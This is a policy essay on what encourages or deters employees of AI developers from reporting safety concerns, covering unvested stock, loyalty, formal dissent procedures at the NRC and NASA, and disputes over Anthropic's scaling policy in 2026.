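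This is far less than the $200,000 expected cost of retaliation. On these numbers, an employee gains financially from reporting only if the chance of losing the unvested stock is below about 2%. Colleagues who own stock would share the benefit of a fix without taking the risk, so each of them has a reason to let someone else report. The share price also leaves out much of the harm the model does to other people, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares.

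The argument that wealth makes it easier for employees to speak up is stronger. Economists often measure how much a loss hurts by the change in the logarithm of a person's wealth, so losing half hurts equally at any level. If an engineer with $200,000 in savings and $2 million in unvested stock lost the stock, their wealth would fall from $2.2 million to $200,000, a loss of ln(11), or about 2.4. A colleague with $20 million in savings and the same unvested stock would lose ln(1.1), or about 0.1. By this measure, the loss hurts the first engineer about 25 times as much.

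How free an employee is to speak depends on the size of their unvested stake relative to everything else they own, so someone with ten times the savings and ten times the unvested stock is no freer. Long-serving staff who have already sold stock should therefore have the most freedom, and recent recruits the least. Most of Anthropic's employees joined after 2024, so many of them probably still have much of their original grant to vest. The study of unemployment benefits is consistent with the idea that financial security encourages reporting, but it did not test whether multimillionaires report more than other people.

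### Internal and external reports

Owning stock should discourage employees from reporting externally more than from reporting internally. Bigus and Momsen cite research in which share prices fell by an average of 2.8%, relative to the market, in the week after a whistleblower's allegations became public. The fall was 7.3% for allegations of earnings manipulation. An engineer with $10 million in stock would lose $280,000 from a 2.8% fall, even without retaliation. An internal report that never leaks avoids this loss.

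Fear of retaliation may also matter less when employees report internally. In a survey of 471 bank employees, *The effects of retaliation on whistleblowing intentions in China banking industry* (2020) found that this fear was the dominant predictor of external but not internal whistleblowing. However, Bigus and Momsen describe an experiment in which university students had weaker incentives to report internally when more of their pay depended on performance. Students have no long-term stake in a company's survival, so the experiment may have missed the benefit that real owners get from fixing a problem early.

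The options study could also have missed successful internal reporting, because every misreporting company in it had been sued. If staff with large option holdings had persuaded other companies to correct their accounts early, those companies would not have been in the sample. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that options discourage people from going to regulators or the press, but it cannot show that options discourage people from using a hotline.

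At an AI developer, owning stock is most likely to encourage employees to report a problem internally when it threatens the company itself and is easy to fix. One example is a security hole that would let a rival steal a model's weights, because few managers would punish someone for finding it. Stock is more likely to keep employees quiet when a fix would delay an important release and the danger falls mainly on the public. Many disputed technical judgments are like this, because the delay would definitely hurt the company while colleagues disagree about whether there is any danger.

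### Rewards and guarantees

A large reward could offset the risk to a person's stock. In an experiment with managers, Rose, Brink and Norman found that when large rewards were available, restricted stock, which has limits on its sale, could make reporting more likely than unrestricted stock (*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, 2018). Without large rewards, restricted stock could make whistleblowing systems less effective.

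The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in qualifying cases. At 20%, it would have to collect $10 million for the reward to replace $2 million in stock. These rewards are only for violations of securities law, and an inadequate safety test may not be one. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would offer no rewards, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The SEC's current program began in August 2011, so the companies in the options study operated almost entirely without such rewards.

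Rewards may also change how people think about reporting. NC State University (2015) describes an experiment in which raising the payment for reporting a fraud made people more likely to report it, but only if they had been offered money from the start. Eileen Taylor, one of the researchers, concluded that an initial offer turns reporting into an economic decision, and that companies should concentrate on anti-retaliation protections that employees trust.

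An AI developer could provide such protection by guaranteeing that anyone who reports in good faith will keep vesting stock for, say, two years, even if dismissed. This would reduce the cost of retaliation much more than unemployment benefits could. It might also attract weak reports from people who expect to be fired, as happened in an experiment on legal protection that Bigus and Momsen review. The company could limit the guarantee to reports that an independent reviewer considers reasonable, but the reviewer would need technical expertise to assess a disputed technical judgment.

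## Studies of loyalty to colleagues and mission

An engineer may keep quiet about a skipped safety test to protect a friend on the testing team, or because they think their employer is the most careful AI developer and don't want to weaken it. But someone who believes in the company's mission may also be the first to object. Psychologists have studied loyalty to colleagues in experiments, while the evidence on loyalty to a mission is more indirect.

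### Fairness against loyalty

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, argue that deciding whether to report someone involves a tradeoff between fairness, which means holding everyone to the same rules, and loyalty, which means favoring one's own group. They ran five studies with 83 to 157 people each, all recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay.

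In one study, 83 people answered questions about whether they valued fairness or loyalty more, such as whether they would rather be friends with someone who is fair to everyone or someone devoted to family and friends. They then rated how likely they would be to report seven offenses, from taking $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who preferred fairness were more willing to report, but the correlation was only 0.28, so the preference explained about 8% of the variation in willingness to report.

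To test whether this preference makes people more willing to report, the researchers randomly assigned 142 people to write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, average willingness to report was 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays. They repeated the experiment with 151 people, presenting the essays and the questions as separate studies so that participants would be less likely to guess the purpose. The gap shrank but remained significant (4.67 against 4.30).

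The essays had the largest effect when the offender was close to the participant. In the original experiment, willingness to report a family member was 4.44 after the fairness essays and 3.56 after the loyalty essays, but willingness to report a stranger hardly differed between the two groups. Loyalty should therefore be a bigger obstacle in a close team of eight than between departments whose members barely know each other.

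Another 135 people recalled a time when they had either reported someone or decided not to. Those who had reported rated fairness as a much stronger reason than loyalty (8.0 against 4.7 out of 10), and those who had kept quiet gave nearly the opposite ratings (4.5 against 7.6). These ratings are weak evidence about people's real motives, because loyalty is a more flattering explanation for silence than fear is.

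The last study came closest to real reporting. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then saw a sloppy piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant. They could recommend blocking that person from future studies and say whether the person had broken the rules. Those who had written about fairness were harsher (4.36 against 3.72). But the participants risked nothing by reporting and would never meet the person they accused.

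None of the experiments had a group write about a neutral topic, so the difference between groups could come from fairness encouraging reports, loyalty discouraging them, or both. In a newspaper article about the research, Waytz and colleagues warned that a five-minute writing task would not cause government contractors to leak confidential information.

### A survey of US federal employees

Government agencies have a public purpose, so their staff are probably a better guide to employees of a company with a mission than Mechanical Turk workers are. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analyzed a 2010 survey that 42,020 federal employees answered, of whom 3,770 had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. It compared 1,764 who had reported the activity to someone with authority to act with 1,312 who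 had not reported it at all.

The researchers grouped the survey questions into 14 factors and estimated how each was related to reporting, holding the others constant. The table's last column applies these estimates to a group in which 57% report, the overall share in the comparison.

| Factor | Change in the odds of reporting for each extra point | Share reporting after a one-point rise |
|---|---|---|
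| Concern for others | 32% higher | 64% |
| Knowing what the official watchdogs do | 16% higher | 61% |
| Seeing the organization as fair | 13% higher | 60% |
| Fear of reprisal | no clear change | 57% |
| Loyalty | 12% lower | 54% |
| Wanting anonymity and protection | 15% lower | 53% |
| Doubts about proof or seriousness | 17% lower | 53% |

Loyalty had a modest effect that was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. The effect of concern for others remained.

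The loyalty questions also measured more than loyalty. They covered worries about getting someone in trouble, harming the agency's reputation, damaging relationships with coworkers and seeming disloyal. Someone could worry about coworkers' reactions without feeling loyal to them. In the simple model of reporting, that worry belongs with the harm from retaliation.

The questions on concern for others asked about the importance of public service, willingness to stand up for other people's rights, and willingness to make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency". Dungan and colleagues acknowledge that the last of these could count as loyalty, but people's answers to it correlated with their answers about serving the public. At least in these agencies, devotion to the organization seems to have accompanied a broader concern that made people more likely to report.

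A mission could easily increase both concern for others and loyalty. If each rose by one point, the estimates imply that the share of people reporting would rise from 57% to about 61%. This assumes the relationships are causal, which the survey cannot show. People answered after deciding whether to report, and those who had reported may have described themselves as public-spirited to justify their decision.

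Dungan and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 150 employed people, who answered questions about their values before learning that the study was about whistleblowing. Concern for others again predicted greater willingness to report, and loyalty predicted lower willingness. None of the other 12 factors was a significant predictor, though a sample of 150 would miss small effects. When participants guessed what influences such decisions, they ranked concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh out of 14, and put protection from reprisal near the top. An AI developer that asked its staff what would encourage them to report might get similarly misleading answers.

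The federal results may not apply well to safety concerns, because about 60% of the wrongdoing was waste and only 4% was a danger to public health or safety. The effect of doubt is the result most relevant to disputed technical judgments, since an engineer who distrusts a test can rarely prove that it is flawed.

### What people say they would do

In much research on whistleblowing, people imagine a situation and say what they would do. Bjørkelo and Bye, in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, describe a study whose participants considered whether they would report a senior officer in their brigade for falsifying an engine's running time during drills. Such questions are easy to ask, but people overestimate their courage when they answer. In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo had an experimenter make a real unethical request of 149 people. Of these, 77% complied,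 14% refused and about 9% reported it.

Stated willingness to report may also have different causes from actual reporting. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Personal traits, working conditions and features of the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to what people said they would do than to what they had done. For example, the threat of retaliation reduced stated willingness but was unrelated to actual reporting.

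Bjørkelo and Bye argue that this last difference may arise because scenario studies measure fear before the decision to report, while surveys of real reporters measure it afterwards. Someone who reported without much fear and then suffered for it will say in a survey that retaliation is likely. This would hide any tendency for frightened people to stay silent.

*Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia and found that the same factors influenced imagined and real decisions. But people underestimated how much retaliation and company compliance measures would affect a real decision. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had found weaker relationships in real cases than in imagined ones, so it is unclear whether scenario studies overstate or understate the effects of these factors. Scenario studies are a safer guide to whether a factor matters than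 to how much it matters.

In the federal survey, loyalty was the strongest predictor of stated willingness to report but one of the weaker significant predictors of actual reporting. Experiments that use imagined situations may therefore exaggerate how much loyalty keeps people quiet.

### How a mission could silence people or make them speak

An engineer who believes in an AI developer's mission may keep quiet because a report could delay a model and let a less careful competitor get ahead. But the same engineer may care more than others about whether the tests work, and so be more willing to complain.

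The simple model of reporting can produce either result. Suppose an engineer values a working test at 200, twice as much as an indifferent colleague would, but puts the harm from a delay that helps a competitor at 50. A change is worth the difference, 150. With a 30% chance of success, the expected benefit of reporting is 45, which exceeds the expected harm from retaliation of 20, so the engineer reports. If the engineer puts the harm from delay at 150 instead, the expected benefit falls to 15 and the engineer keeps quiet. Two equally committed colleagues could therefore behave differently because they disagree about how much harm would come from helping a competitor.

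*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) is a classic account of how people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). Loyalty can make people stay and try to change an organization they would otherwise have left, which supports the prediction that committed staff will speak up.

But Hirschman also explains why they might do so late. People who have sacrificed a lot to join something feel a strong need to like it, so they put off admitting doubts. His example is emigrants to the United States, who had left their homes and friends. When the doubts become too strong to suppress, some emigrants move again and others blame themselves. If the country is too obviously at fault, they try to make it live up to its ideals, and "voice will come into its own with unusual force".

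An AI researcher who gave up an academic career to work on safety at a developer has also made a large sacrifice. Such a researcher might at first decide that they have misunderstood a bad test result, especially if colleagues they admire think the test is fine. They might object only after several similar results, though perhaps very forcefully. By then the model may already be public. This reasoning is an analogy from American history, not a finding about employees. It also fits early staff better than someone who joined a rich company in 2026 mainly for the pay.

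Self-blame is a particular danger with disputed technical judgments. An engineer who distrusts a test has to consider that the colleagues who designed it may be right, whereas one who learns that a required test never took place has little reason to doubt their own understanding. The Psychologist, summarizing research by Miceli and colleagues (2012), reports that people are less likely to speak out when coworkers dismiss their concern. In a loyal team, one respected person could dismiss a concern without meaning to silence anyone.

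Hirschman argues that voice weakens when the members who care most about quality leave. If the staff who worry most about safety resign, those who remain may look loyal and content partly because the critics have left. A lack of hotline reports after many resignations is therefore weak evidence that the problem has been solved.

The possibility of leaving can also make complaints more effective. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaders can prevent costly departures by changing policy, and members who speak up get a share of what this saves. If a researcher's departure would cost a company $3 million and a better test would cost $1 million, the company gains by improving the test to keep the researcher. But if managers are sure that the researcher will never leave, they lose this reason to improve it. Committed staff might therefore get less in return for speaking up, even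 if they do it more often.

In an experiment by Hildreth and colleagues (2016), cited by Dungan and colleagues, reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report unethical behavior. This seems to contradict the essay experiments, but participants may have understood "loyalty" differently. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that people deciding whether to report often face conflicting loyalties, and that reminding them of the larger group they belong to may make reporting easier. At an AI developer, an engineer's loyalty to the testing team could discourage reporting, while loyalty to the company or the public could encourage it.

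The federal survey is the best evidence here on staff with a public purpose, but it cannot fully separate these explanations. It had no question about whether employees thought a report would help a rival, and federal agencies rarely have rivals. Oelrich cites studies from the military, nursing and medicine in which fear of retaliation discouraged reporting, but fear is a different cause from belief in a mission. A better study would separately measure commitment to the mission, closeness to colleagues and beliefs about competitors, then track who reported.

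### What staff at AI developers have said

In 2024 an Anthropic employee described raising concerns on Slack, which fits the prediction that committed staff speak up. But *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many insiders did not know, understand or trust their companies' systems. It quotes one person who felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

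Neither of these people mentioned loyalty or the mission. Ignorance and fear, including the fear of losing colleagues' goodwill, explain their silence more easily. The fear of losing goodwill may be realistic. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe research in which people who had taken part in questionable behavior often disparaged those who spoke out against it. An engineer who questions a release implicitly criticizes everyone who approved it, and in a company with a moral mission those colleagues may take the criticism personally.

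In six cases at AI and technology companies where the whistleblower's identity is known, AIWI found that the whistleblower tried internal channels before going outside the company. Hirschman's account would predict this of people who cared about the organization. But these cases became public because someone went outside, so they leave out people who stayed silent and people whose managers fixed the problem. They therefore cannot show what a typical committed employee does.

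Better evidence may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI designed for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers how employees experience the handling of risk at their companies, and AIWI has promised a report. Questions about why people kept a concern to themselves would be especially useful if they listed worry about helping a competitor, worry about hurting a colleague and fear of retaliation as separate answers.

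### Whether loyalty reduces internal or external reports

Loyalty to close colleagues should reduce both internal and external reporting, because a friend can get into trouble either way. The federal survey fits this. Loyalty predicted less reporting overall, but among people who did report, neither loyalty nor concern for others predicted whether they used only internal channels. People were more likely to use only internal channels if they thought their agency was fair or had been taught about whistleblowing by it.

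Loyalty may still affect internal and external reporting differently. The results are consistent with one extra point of loyalty doing anything from lowering the odds of staying internal by 11% to raising them by 21%. Only 359 people had reported externally, and 272 of them had also reported internally. The external category also included union representatives and government watchdogs as well as the press, and a loyal civil servant may not see telling another part of the government as a betrayal.

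Belief in the mission should discourage external reports more than internal ones, because an internal report avoids most of the damage that going to the press would do to the company. Suppose an engineer values a change at 150 and thinks that going to the press has a 50% chance of achieving it but would certainly do the company 100 worth of damage. The expected benefit is 75, which is less than the damage, so going to the press looks harmful to the mission even before the engineer considers retaliation.

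If the engineer decides that the company has abandoned its mission, damage to the company no longer counts as a loss, and the engineer will go to the press as long as the expected harm from retaliation is below 75. A developer that ignores internal reports may therefore turn its most committed employees into external critics, though the federal survey found only a weak, statistically insignificant tendency for people with more concern for others to report outside their organization.

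A developer can try to make internal reporting feel loyal. Waytz and colleagues suggest emphasizing fairness in mission statements and codes of ethics, and describing whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to the greater good. This is easy to do, but the essay experiments measured its effect only minutes later. Staff who have watched managers dismiss a colleague's safety concern are unlikely to believe a code of ethics that says raising such concerns is loyal.

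## Formal dissent procedures for disputed technical judgments

Managers who dismiss a safety concern may be right to do so. A hotline investigator can usually establish what happened at a company, but not whether an expert's judgment was sound. Organizations whose experts often disagree about danger have therefore written separate procedures for dissent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has had one for decades, and NASA built a stronger one after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

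### What an investigator can substantiate

Suppose an anonymous report alleges that a manager claimed $900 for a client dinner that never took place. The investigator can ask the restaurant for its records, ask the client about the dinner and read the company's expense rules. None of this takes special training, and hardly anyone will dispute the finding.

A report that a safety evaluation was too weak is much harder to investigate. The investigator can find out which tests the company ran and on which version of the model. But whether those tests were enough depends on how likely they were to miss a dangerous ability and how much risk the company should accept. Closing the case as unsubstantiated means only that nobody proved the evaluation inadequate, but managers may read it as proof that the evaluation was adequate.

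In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promises to investigate every noncompliance report, but to take corrective action only if it substantiates the allegation. It must tell the board promptly about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, while unsubstantiated reports go into the board's quarterly updates. An outside reviewer checks compliance with the RSP about once a year, but looks only at procedure, so would probably not reopen a dispute about whether an evaluation was good enough.

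### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

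The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and 45% would have ticked the same box. Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

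If an employee had sent the same criticisms to the hotline, an investigator could have checked only some of them:

| Criticism | What would settle it | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | The survey responses | True, and Anthropic was expected to correct it |
| The lowest possible answer was "below 50%" | The survey form | True, and a significant weakness |
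| The follow-up messages put pressure on staff | The messages and interviews | Possible, but the summaries gave no sign of strong pressure |
| The evidence does not support the conclusion | Expert judgment | True |
| The conclusion is wrong | Expert judgment and outside evidence | False |

The miscounted answer alone would substantiate the report, but Anthropic could correct that number without answering the main objection. METR avoided this problem by rating each major claim separately on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed with it. Separate ratings suit a technical dispute much better than a single finding.

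Anthropic's response dealt with the smaller points. METR published two versions of its review because it expected the company to correct the survey result and describe the question more accurately. Neither change would strengthen the evidence. Anthropic (2026) had already conceded part of the wider problem on February 10, writing that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

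The review was also slow by the standards of AI development. METR began on March 6 and delivered its final versions 52 days later, on April 27. By then Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication but did not use it.

Anthropic's staff also disagree about such questions. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that senior people argued on both sides. An employee on the losing side could hardly have used a noncompliance report, because nobody had broken a rule.

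### Whether Mythos Preview was "publicly deployed"

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, the day version 3.0 of the RSP took effect. That version required Anthropic to publish a discussion of a new model's risks when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. Anthropic published the discussion on April 7, when it announced the model. But some partner organizations had already been using the model for several weeks.

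The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this was probably a violation. On April 7 the model was still available only to the launch partners and about 40 other organizations, yet Anthropic cited the rule on public deployment when it explained why it was publishing. According to the post, there seems to be no principled reason to count the 40 organizations' access as public but not the partners' earlier access.

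One commenter thought the natural test of public deployment was whether members of the general public could use the model, and none could. On that reading, Anthropic had not yet deployed the model publicly, and the discussion was early. The commenter suggested that the system card, Anthropic's description of the model and its tests, might contain wording left over from a planned general release. Others replied that Anthropic should not benefit from the vagueness of its own commitments.

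Anthropic does not appear to have answered the post directly. In the system card, Anthropic said it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities. In a separate risk assessment, it called the arrangement a limited-release research preview for certain customers. Both statements fit the narrow reading of "public", but neither explains why Anthropic cited the rule.

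The post also examines a second rule, which gave Anthropic 30 days to publish after determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The author could not tell whether that counted as significant. The RSP also set no deadline for making that determination, so the 30 days might not have begun when staff first used the model.

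A noncompliance report can also lead to a disputed judgment. In this case the dispute is about the meaning of a word, so investigators could establish every date and still not know whether Anthropic broke its policy. Anthropic also blamed an ambiguous definition for one of its earlier, much simpler lapses. It admitted in 2024 that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the end of a three-month interval.

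Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves deployment decisions, also makes judgment calls about what the policy means. Staff can send a report to an executive who does not work for the officer, but that executive may still have to rely on the officer's interpretation. The July text still leaves "publicly deploy" undefined. A written ruling on the term's meaning from someone who had not approved the deployment would settle the question for future cases, even if half the staff disagreed.

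### How the NRC handles dissent

An employee who helps write or review an NRC document can use the non-concurrence process, one of the agency's two formal dissent procedures, to object before the document is final. The employee fills in a form, and the agency has to respond formally in writing, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*.

The second procedure, the differing professional opinion, lets someone challenge a decision or position outside document review. For example, an inspector who had no part in writing a colleague's report on a plant could not use non-concurrence to dispute it, but could file a differing professional opinion. So could someone unhappy with the agency's answer to a non-concurrence. The NRC (2015) opened this procedure to contractors as well as employees.

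In outline, a differing professional opinion goes through five steps:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement informally with managers.
2. If that fails, the employee files a written statement of the position in dispute and the reasons for disagreeing with it.
3. The agency appoints an ad hoc panel of people with relevant expertise who did not make the decision.
4. The panel studies the question and reports to a senior manager, who decides and gives reasons.
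5. The employee can appeal to a more senior official.

The panel asks whether the agency's technical position is right, and nobody has to prove misconduct at any stage. Managers can change the position without finding that anyone did anything wrong, which also makes it easier for a colleague to accept a ruling against them.

In 2002, a special panel recommended that the NRC add the appeal, a 120-day limit on each case, a single manager for the whole program and a requirement to talk informally before filing (NRC 2002, slides). The agency revised the program in 2004. The requirement to talk first probably resolves many disagreements with little effort, but it also lets managers know who has filed, which matters less where they could have guessed anyway.

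### Delays and careers

The NRC received 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and late 2014, or two to three a year, according to NRC (2014). Staff withdrew one, and the agency issued 24 decisions. These totals do not show how many decisions changed the disputed position, so they cannot be used to estimate a filer's chance of success.

The NRC then had just under 4,000 employees, so the rate was about 0.07 filings per 100 employees a year. At that rate, a company of 5,300 would receive about four a year. That is several times the 0.6 product safety reports that ordinary hotline rates imply for a company of that size, even though the NRC count leaves out non-concurrences. The NRC employs far more safety experts than an ordinary company does, so its rate is probably the better starting point for an AI developer's research staff.

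Delay has been a problem for at least 25 years. In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found that only one of seven offices met the suggested timetable for the less formal cases the agency then also accepted, and that more formal cases could take years. In 2018 the agency looked for ways to improve both current procedures (Harrison, 2018, in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*), and the NRC (2023) introduced a rapid resolution process with new timeliness targets. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, still recommended faster decisions, ways to settle cases without escalation, and less effort on matters of little safety importance.

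At a 2002 meeting, the NRC heard that panel members considered the procedure a good way to evaluate differing views, while the people who filed were sharply divided (NRC, 2002). Many felt it had dealt adequately with their concerns. Others complained about delays, the quality of the panel and a lack of feedback, and there was a perception among filers that using the procedure could harm a career at the agency.

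In the agency-wide survey that the NRC described in 2014, only 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use the procedure, but 18% worried that it could affect their career development and another 46% were unsure. Few respondents had ever used it. However, Utility Dive reports on an internal study in which everyone who had filed a differing professional opinion and answered a 2016 survey felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement.

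The 2016 result needs caution because, with two or three filings a year, there may have been only a handful of respondents, and those with a grievance had the most reason to answer. Someone who loses an argument and then misses a promotion may also wrongly assume that the first caused the second. Still, the inspector general had found a strong belief that filing harmed careers 16 years earlier, and in 2019 the NRC was still considering how staff should raise allegations of retaliation. An agency can evidently run a dissent procedure for decades without convincing its own experts that it is safe to use.

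### NASA after Columbia

Foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. NASA engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. A hotline investigator who demands proof that an evaluation was too weak would place the same burden on an AI engineer.

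NASA responded by giving engineering, safety and medical officials authority independent of program managers, who have to meet budgets and schedules. Under its program management rules, a person who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The dispute then goes to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to NASA's administrator.

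The joint statement of facts would have helped in both 2026 disputes. Anthropic and its critics could have quickly agreed on who used Mythos Preview and when, and then argued only about what "public" meant.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam on its fuel tank might still break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter at the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials let the decision stand. Discovery landed safely, though one safe flight is little evidence of who was right. Unlike with Columbia, the person in charge knew about the dissent and had to answer it.

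### The cost of reviewing concerns

Most concerns about disputed technical judgments may be wrong. Suppose an AI developer receives 20 concerns, of which two are right. Expert reviewers uphold 80% of the right concerns and 20% of the wrong ones. On average, they uphold 1.6 right concerns (2 × 0.8) and 3.6 wrong ones (18 × 0.2). Only 31% of the upheld concerns are therefore right (1.6 ÷ 5.2), even though the reviewers have an 80% chance of judging each concern correctly.

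The company could improve this figure by asking a second panel to confirm every concern the first upholds, or it could let people appeal, as the NRC does. The table's figures are for a second panel that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| Procedure | Reviews needed | Right concerns upheld | Wrong concerns upheld | Share of upheld concerns that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
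| One review | 20 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 31% |
| Second panel must confirm | 25.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 64% |
| Everyone who loses appeals | 34.8 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 23% |
| One review by better experts (90% accurate) | 20 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |

Appeals recover most of the correct concerns that the first panel missed, but they also lead to many more wrong ones being upheld. Requiring confirmation reduces the number of wrong concerns upheld, but causes more correct ones to be missed. Using better reviewers is the only change in the table that avoids this tradeoff, but at an AI developer those reviewers may be the same people who designed the test.

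Reviews also take up experts' time. If three experts each spend ten working days on a concern, 20 reviews take 600 working days, or 375 for each correct concern upheld. The NRC's critics reasonably ask for effort in proportion to the safety stakes.

The cost of an error depends on what the company does next. Suppose it delays a release whenever reviewers uphold a concern, and each delay costs $1 million. With one review, 5.2 delays catch 1.6 real problems, so the delays are worthwhile if an uncorrected problem would cost more than $3.25 million on average. If each review costs $50,000, that threshold rises to about $3.9 million. Without any review, the company would have to delay 20 releases to catch two problems, and the threshold would be $10 million.

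A model that might help someone kill thousands of people could easily cause harm exceeding those amounts, so the company should act on upheld concerns even though most of them are wrong. About 2.7% of rejected concerns are right (0.4 ÷ 14.8), so if the possible harm exceeds about $37 million, even a rejected concern may justify a million-dollar delay. These results depend on invented numbers, and the NRC figures do not show how accurate its panels are. An AI developer could measure its own panels' accuracy by having two panels separately judge some of the same concerns and by checking old decisions against later evidence.

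AI models may make a first review much faster. For its August Risk Report, Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and Slack channels and asked it to look for omissions and misleading statements. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes. It found that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but published the report without addressing them in more detail. A model is a poor final judge of claims about its own developer's models, but it could help a human panel decide which concerns deserve 30 days of experts' time.

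### Protecting people who turn out to be wrong

If most concerns are mistaken, a company has to decide whether to protect the people who raised them. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) studied a related problem in a laboratory experiment on corporate fraud, comparing "belief-based" protection, which employees could easily obtain, with "fact-based" protection, which set a stricter standard.

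Belief-based protection increased both truthful and fraudulent reports. The fraudulent ones gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Fact-based protection reduced these problems. In the example above, if generous protection raised right concerns from two to three and wrong ones from 18 to 42, the company would catch 2.4 real problems instead of 1.6. But it would need 45 reviews instead of 20, and only 22% of the upheld concerns would be right. Reviewers who know this may stop reading carefully.

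The experiment was about false claims by employees with something to gain. It did not test sincere people who misread the evidence, though they are probably much more common in technical disputes. Critics of whistleblower laws worry especially about unproductive employees who want to avoid dismissal. An engineer with that motive could invent a doubt about a safety test, and colleagues would find it hard to prove the doubt insincere. But the engineer would have to defend it to a panel of experts, which is harder than making an accusation on a web form.

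Strict protection, which covers only people whose concerns are upheld, would silence many people with good evidence, because nobody in a real dispute knows in advance who will win. In the example, an engineer who is 60% sure of being right has a 56% chance of being upheld by the reviewers (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and so a 44% chance of having no protection. Even an engineer who was certainly right would have a 20% chance of being left unprotected.

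A sensible compromise would be to protect anyone who sets out evidence and reasons that a competent colleague could take seriously. This standard resembles the "reasonable cause" that SB 53 requires, but it would not require a specific and substantial danger. The panel could decide whether a concern meets the standard before it decides whether the concern is right, so that an engineer who loses the argument would still be protected.

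### Are nuclear regulators and NASA a better guide than corporate hotlines?

Hotline research is still the better guide to ordinary misconduct at an AI developer. The two agencies' experience is much closer to the problem of disputed technical judgments, because their experts also disagree about rare disasters, few people understand a given question, and a concern may be honest but mistaken.

Their working conditions are less similar. Federal employees have considerable protection against dismissal, and neither agency can take away stock worth millions. Their staff also have a legal duty to the public, and inspectors general and Congress can ask why an agency ignored a warning. Most employees of AI developers in the United States have none of this security. If people with secure government jobs still feel that dissent has damaged their careers, a developer should not expect a written promise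 to be enough. But an AI researcher whom managers exclude from interesting work can often find another well-paid job quickly, while fewer employers need a nuclear regulator's skills. The NRC's record is therefore better evidence that subtle retaliation happens than of how much it would deter people at an AI developer.

The timetable is the part of the NRC's procedure that would be hardest to apply to AI developers. A 120-day case that started when Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally would have ended on June 24, 11 weeks after the public announcement. A reactor license lasts for decades, so the NRC often has time to correct a decision. An AI developer can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't undo harm that users have already done.

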